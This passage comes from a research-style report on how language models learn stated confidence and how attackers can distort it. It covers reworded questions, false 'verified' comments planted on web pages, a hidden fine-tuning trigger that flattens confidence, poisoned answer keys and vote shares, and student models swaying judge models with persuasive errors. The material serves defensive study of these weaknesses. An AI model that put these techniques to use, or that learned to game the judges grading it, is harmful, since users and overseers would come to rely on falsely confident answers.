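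On harder questions, the order may be different. Ding compared three signals on 50 GPQA cases from gpt-4.1-mini. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence, and 0.19 for the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its own answer was correct. But stated confidence was better for choosing which answers to withhold. With so few cases, all these differences could be due to chance. Developers should therefore measure how good a model's stated confidence already is before replacing it.

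### All the sources side by side

No experiment has trained one model on every source, so the table below combines results from separate experiments with reasoning about how each target works. The last column gives the most likely failure when a question differs from those in training.

| Source | Event it measures | Labels needed | Main assumption | Typical failure on novel inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
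| Sample agreement | Another answer from the model would match | None | Wrong answers differ from one another | High confidence in mistakes the model repeats |
| Token probability | The model would write these words | None | Predictable text is correct | Confidence stays high as questions get harder |
| Success rate | Another attempt would match the key | Answer key and many attempts per question | New questions resemble the labeled ones | Confidence follows consistency instead of accuracy |
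| Outcome label | The verifier accepts this answer | One check per answer | The verifier is accurate | Overconfidence on unfamiliar subjects |
| Mix of success rate and outcome | A blend of the two events above | Answer key and many attempts per question | Both assumptions above | Too little confidence on easy questions if training targets are balanced |
| Human vote share | Another annotator would choose this label | Several votes per item | Disagreement reflects real uncertainty, and the pool is representative | Wrong split for a different group of people |
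| Teacher's own confidence | The teacher's answer is right | None beyond those used to build or inform the teacher | The student has the same information | Near certainty about things only the teacher knows |
| Teacher's grade | The teacher would accept this answer | None, but the teacher needs good evidence | The evidence settles the question | Approval of errors that teacher and student share |
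| Market price | The exchange will settle the market as "Yes" | None, but the question needs active traders | Prices match how often events happen | Guesses based on typical prices, even for questions unlike those people trade |
| Crowd forecast | The event will happen, in the forecasters' combined judgment | None, but outcomes help in weighting forecasters | The method of combining forecasts suits the evidence they share | Forecasts too close to 50% when forecasters hold separate evidence |

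## What adversarial inputs do to trained confidence

A model's confidence can be wrong by accident on unfamiliar questions, but someone can also make it wrong on purpose. They can alter an input so that a trained model states the wrong confidence in its answer, or alter the source of its target confidences so that the model learns the wrong confidence and states it to every user. Most experiments concern altered inputs.

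### Changing the question

In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) searched for small changes in wording that lower a model's stated confidence. They tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo on 200 questions from each of three datasets: a set of medical exam questions, TruthfulQA, and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning). The models had no special calibration training and stated a confidence only because they were prompted to.

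Replacing words with synonyms lowered confidence on 29% of questions, by an average of 18.5 percentage points on those questions. It also changed 22% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones. Substituting, swapping and deleting words lowered confidence on 42.5% of questions by a similar amount, and changed 42% of right answers and 74% of wrong ones. GPT-4o was somewhat more stable, as the same edits lowered its confidence on 38% of questions, by 11 points, and changed 13% of its right answers.

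Lower confidence is appropriate when an answer has become wrong. A more worrying result is that confidence fell so little when answers changed. Adding 20 random words about uncertainty to Llama-3-8B's instructions changed 45% of its right answers on average but lowered its average confidence by only 0.3 points. Even when Obadinma and Zhu deleted most of the words in a question, average confidence changed by less than 15 points.

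They did not try to raise the models' confidence, and expected little room to do so because it was already so high. Calibration training creates that room, since an attacker could push a model that has learned to state 30% confidence back up to 90%.

The defenses tested mostly failed. Paraphrasing each prompt before the model read it changed the model's confidence even without an attack. In one setup, it raised Llama-3-8B's average confidence on harmless StrategyQA prompts by 25 points. Two filters meant to catch suspicious prompts missed most attacks in most cases. Training for stability may work better, at least against ordinary rewording. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training safety classifiers to give consistent verdicts on paraphrases cut their ECE by up to 40%.

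Making confidence more stable can also make it less informative. A classifier that always outputs 70% would be perfectly robust, but its output wouldn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes slight changes to images that alter a model's confidence but not its answer. Training confidence classifiers to resist these changes made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

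### Models are suggestible about what they don't know

Confidence seems easiest to manipulate when a model has little knowledge of the subject. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), models that started with lower confidence were more likely to change their answers under persuasion. Asking models to state their confidence made their answers less robust in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset.

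Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, propose that merely mentioning a claim raises a model's confidence in it, especially if the model has little information about it. To test this, they collected ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions and asked Qwen3-8B for its confidence in each candidate separately. As in Damani and colleagues' check of RLCR, the confidences should add up to no more than 1. The total often exceeded 1, and its mean and median were higher for questions the model had answered wrongly.

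In one example, GPT-4.1 was asked how many years a Tunisian mufti held office. It gave 85% confidence to its own answer, 17 years, but also gave 90% each to 11 years and the correct answer, three years. Its confidence across all the candidate answers added up to 619%.

The remedy is to divide the confidence in the main answer by the total. If c₀ is that confidence and cᵢ is the confidence in alternative i, the normalized confidence is

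c₀ / max(1, c₀ + Σ wᵢcᵢ)

The weight wᵢ is small if an alternative repeats another one or doesn't contradict the main answer. In the example, 0.85 falls to 0.14. The full method, DINCO, averages this number with sample agreement. These are the ECEs, where "unadjusted" is the probability the model gives to "Yes" when asked whether its answer is correct:

| Model and questions | Unadjusted | Sample agreement | Normalized | DINCO |
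|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

DINCO's normalization corrects for a model that accepts too many answers by dividing its confidence in one answer by its total confidence across the candidates. It can't correct a firm misconception, because if a model accepts one wrong answer and rejects the others, that total is already about 1 and dividing by it changes little. An attacker could try to produce this pattern with text that supports one wrong answer and discredits the alternatives. Wang and Stengel-Eskin did not test DINCO against such attacks.

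### Tests of models trained for calibration

Several experiments in 2026 attacked Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that chooses among fixed options and returns probabilities without writing out any reasoning. TypeSafe trained it with a method it calls reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) notes that the company has not disclosed the reward, so the exact confidence target is unknown.

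Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Fast to Doubt?*, gave two versions of Jev and two similar models 1,440 simulated web pages, each with a short calculation or comparison to make. They then added a comment to each page that either stated a wrong answer as verified or gave the numbers a false meaning. The original numbers stayed on the page, so the right answer did not change. These are the ECEs:

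| Model | No false comment | False answer | False meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Luna Decisions (OpenAI) | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Decision-1 (Microsoft) | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

When a comment on the page gave a false answer, Jev 1.13's accuracy fell from 95% to 37%, but its average confidence fell only from 93% to 83%. Three-quarters of the errors that the comment caused came with at least 80% confidence, so a program that accepts only answers at or above that level would still have accepted them. Jev 1.14 resisted false answers much better, but it was even more miscalibrated when the comment instead changed the meaning of the numbers.

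A model trained with a proper scoring rule can still fail this way, because it learns the average outcome for inputs like those in training. Suppose comments marked "verified" are right 95% of the time in the training data. A model that trusts them is then well calibrated on similar pages. If an attacker writes only false comments and marks them "verified", that 95% falls to zero, and the training reward did not prepare the model for the change.

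*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to a controlled test of calibration training. It compares two versions of a small open model that differ only in an added stage of reinforcement learning for calibration. On 4,380 altered inputs, the attacks turned 45.7% of right decisions into wrong ones in both versions. Among decisions with at least 80% confidence, 29.4% were wrong without the extra stage and 29.3% with it. The attacks were developed against Jev, so attacks aimed at these two versions might have shown a difference between them. But the result suggests that calibration on ordinary inputs alone gives little protection.

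Reasoning helped when the model could check the claim. On 48 of the web tasks, Li and colleagues compared Luna Decisions with GPT-6 Luna, which uses the same base model but can reason first. Both were told to treat outside claims cautiously. About 30 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy on the misleading pages from 39% to 96% and average response time from 0.29 to 1.94 seconds. By contrast, one model that Hu and colleagues tested became 7.5 points more likely to follow planted commands after developers added reasoning and further reinforcement learning. The web tasks were easy to check because the numbers were on the page. A few tokens of reasoning may be much less useful against a false claim about an obscure fact.

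Another approach is to train a model to separate its instructions from untrusted evidence. *TrustJev* (2026) reports that a model trained this way kept 95.8% accuracy when an attacker had 32 attempts at each input, compared with 81.0% for the strongest alternative. This result does not show whether the model's confidence was calibrated. Screening out false statements would not be enough either, because *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) found that a single true but misleading statement can lead models to wrong answers, some with at least 80% stated confidence.

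None of these experiments trained the same language model on targets from different sources and then attacked each version, so nobody has measured how the choice of source affects a language model's robustness. The nearest comparison used image networks. Networks trained on CIFAR-10H's vote shares were slightly more accurate under a weak attack than networks trained on the official labels, but had almost no advantage under a strong one.

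### Who could change the targets?

An attacker who changes the training targets doesn't need access to the finished model. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) demonstrates an extreme case, in which the attacker controls fine-tuning. The training target for questions containing a hidden trigger was an even spread of probability over the answer options. The model learned to give the options nearly equal probabilities when the trigger was present, while its top answer stayed the same. Ordinary questions were unaffected, so a normal calibration test would miss the problem.

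Most attackers would have less access and could change only some of the targets. How they could do so depends on the source:

| Source | Who could change the target | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample agreement | Anyone whose text the model reads while answering | Planted text changes answers | Samples agree on the planted answer, which gets a high target |
| Success rate or outcome label | Anyone who can edit or leak the answer key | Keys contain errors | Deliberate errors teach false confidence about chosen subjects |
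| Vote share | Careless or coordinated annotators | The choice of annotators affects the votes | A small group shifts targets on purpose |
| Teacher or judge | Whoever writes the text it grades, including the student | Arguments and style sway verdicts | The student learns high confidence in persuasive errors |
| Market price | A trader with enough money | Single traders can move prices | A model learns the distorted price |

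An attacker can easily change how often a model's samples agree if the model searches the web while developers collect the targets, because one misleading page could affect every sample. If the model answers from memory, the attacker would have to get the false claim into its earlier training data, which is harder. Planted text doesn't always produce agreement. In *PROOF* (2026), adversarial rewording stopped models from giving between 9% and 79% of the answers they had got right, depending on the model and the wording, but models switched to the answer suggested by a false hint in at most 28% of eligible cases. If the new answers differ from one another, agreement falls, and the lower target gives developers some warning. A planted answer that every sample repeats is more dangerous because it looks just like the consistent errors that models make without an attack.

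An answer key is harder for an attacker to reach, but mistakes in it can favor the model even without an attack. Hu and colleagues originally took 591 of their 862 reference answers from Jev's stable responses. In a blind check, three other AI agents disputed seven of these answers. Five proved wrong, which meant that five of Jev's mistakes had been scored as correct.

A leaked answer key raises a model's success rate in training even if every answer in it is correct. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 20% of the training questions and gets half of the others right. Its average success rate is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. If the memorized questions look like the rest, the model learns to state 60% confidence on new questions, though it gets only half of them right.

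The fewer annotators there are, the more each one can change a vote share. With five votes, one person can shift it by 20 percentage points, while with 51 votes it takes five people to shift it by about ten. Careless annotators also lower the vote share of an obvious label. For example, if 10% of annotators click at random among ten categories, the share for "cat" on a clear picture of a cat falls from 100% to 91%.

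The student writes the text that the judge reads, so the judge may be manipulated without an outside attacker. In Hu and colleagues' tests, adding a flawed argument that contained no command reversed 77% of Jev's correct decisions. A student rewarded by such a judge could learn to write similar arguments. Training the judge to resist manipulation may help against only some kinds. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested reward models against word substitutions and found that the correlation between the strength of such training and robustness ranged from 0.09 to 0.72, depending on the training method.

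Markets have a defense against manipulation that the other sources lack, because people can make money by correcting a false price. Someone who buys shares at 60 cents when the true chance is 30% loses 30 cents per share on average, and the traders on the other side gain it. But this defense depends on other traders noticing. In a thin market, a small bet just before developers record the price might be enough to distort it. Averaging the price over several days would make manipulation more expensive.

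### Why more data doesn't average out deliberate errors

Random errors average out in training, but an attacker can choose errors that all point the same way. These act as bias, not noise.

An attacker can also concentrate false labels on one subject. Suppose developers have 100,000 outcome labels, 2,000 of them for answers about a certain medicine, and 30% of those answers are right. If the attacker changes 1,000 of the medicine labels from "wrong" to "right", the share marked right rises from 30% to 80%. The model learns to state 80%, which gives an excess Brier score of 0.5², or 0.25, on those answers. Across the full dataset, the share marked right rises by only one percentage point. If 1,000 labels chosen at random from the full dataset were flipped instead, the model would learn about 30.4% for the medicine.

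Collecting more labels from the same source doesn't help if the attacker keeps changing the same share of them. If the attacker can change only 1,000 labels, adding unaltered labels reduces the effect. At that limit, with 20,000 labels about the medicine, the share marked right would be 35%.

A median can resist a small coordinated group better than a mean. If 100 forecasters say 30% and ten attackers say 99%, the mean rises to 36% but the median stays at 30%. Taking the median doesn't work for outcome labels, because their median is normally 0 or 1 even when the true probability is 30%. For outcome labels, developers need a sample of answers on each subject checked by someone outside the attacker's control, since a test set from the same source would contain the same false labels.
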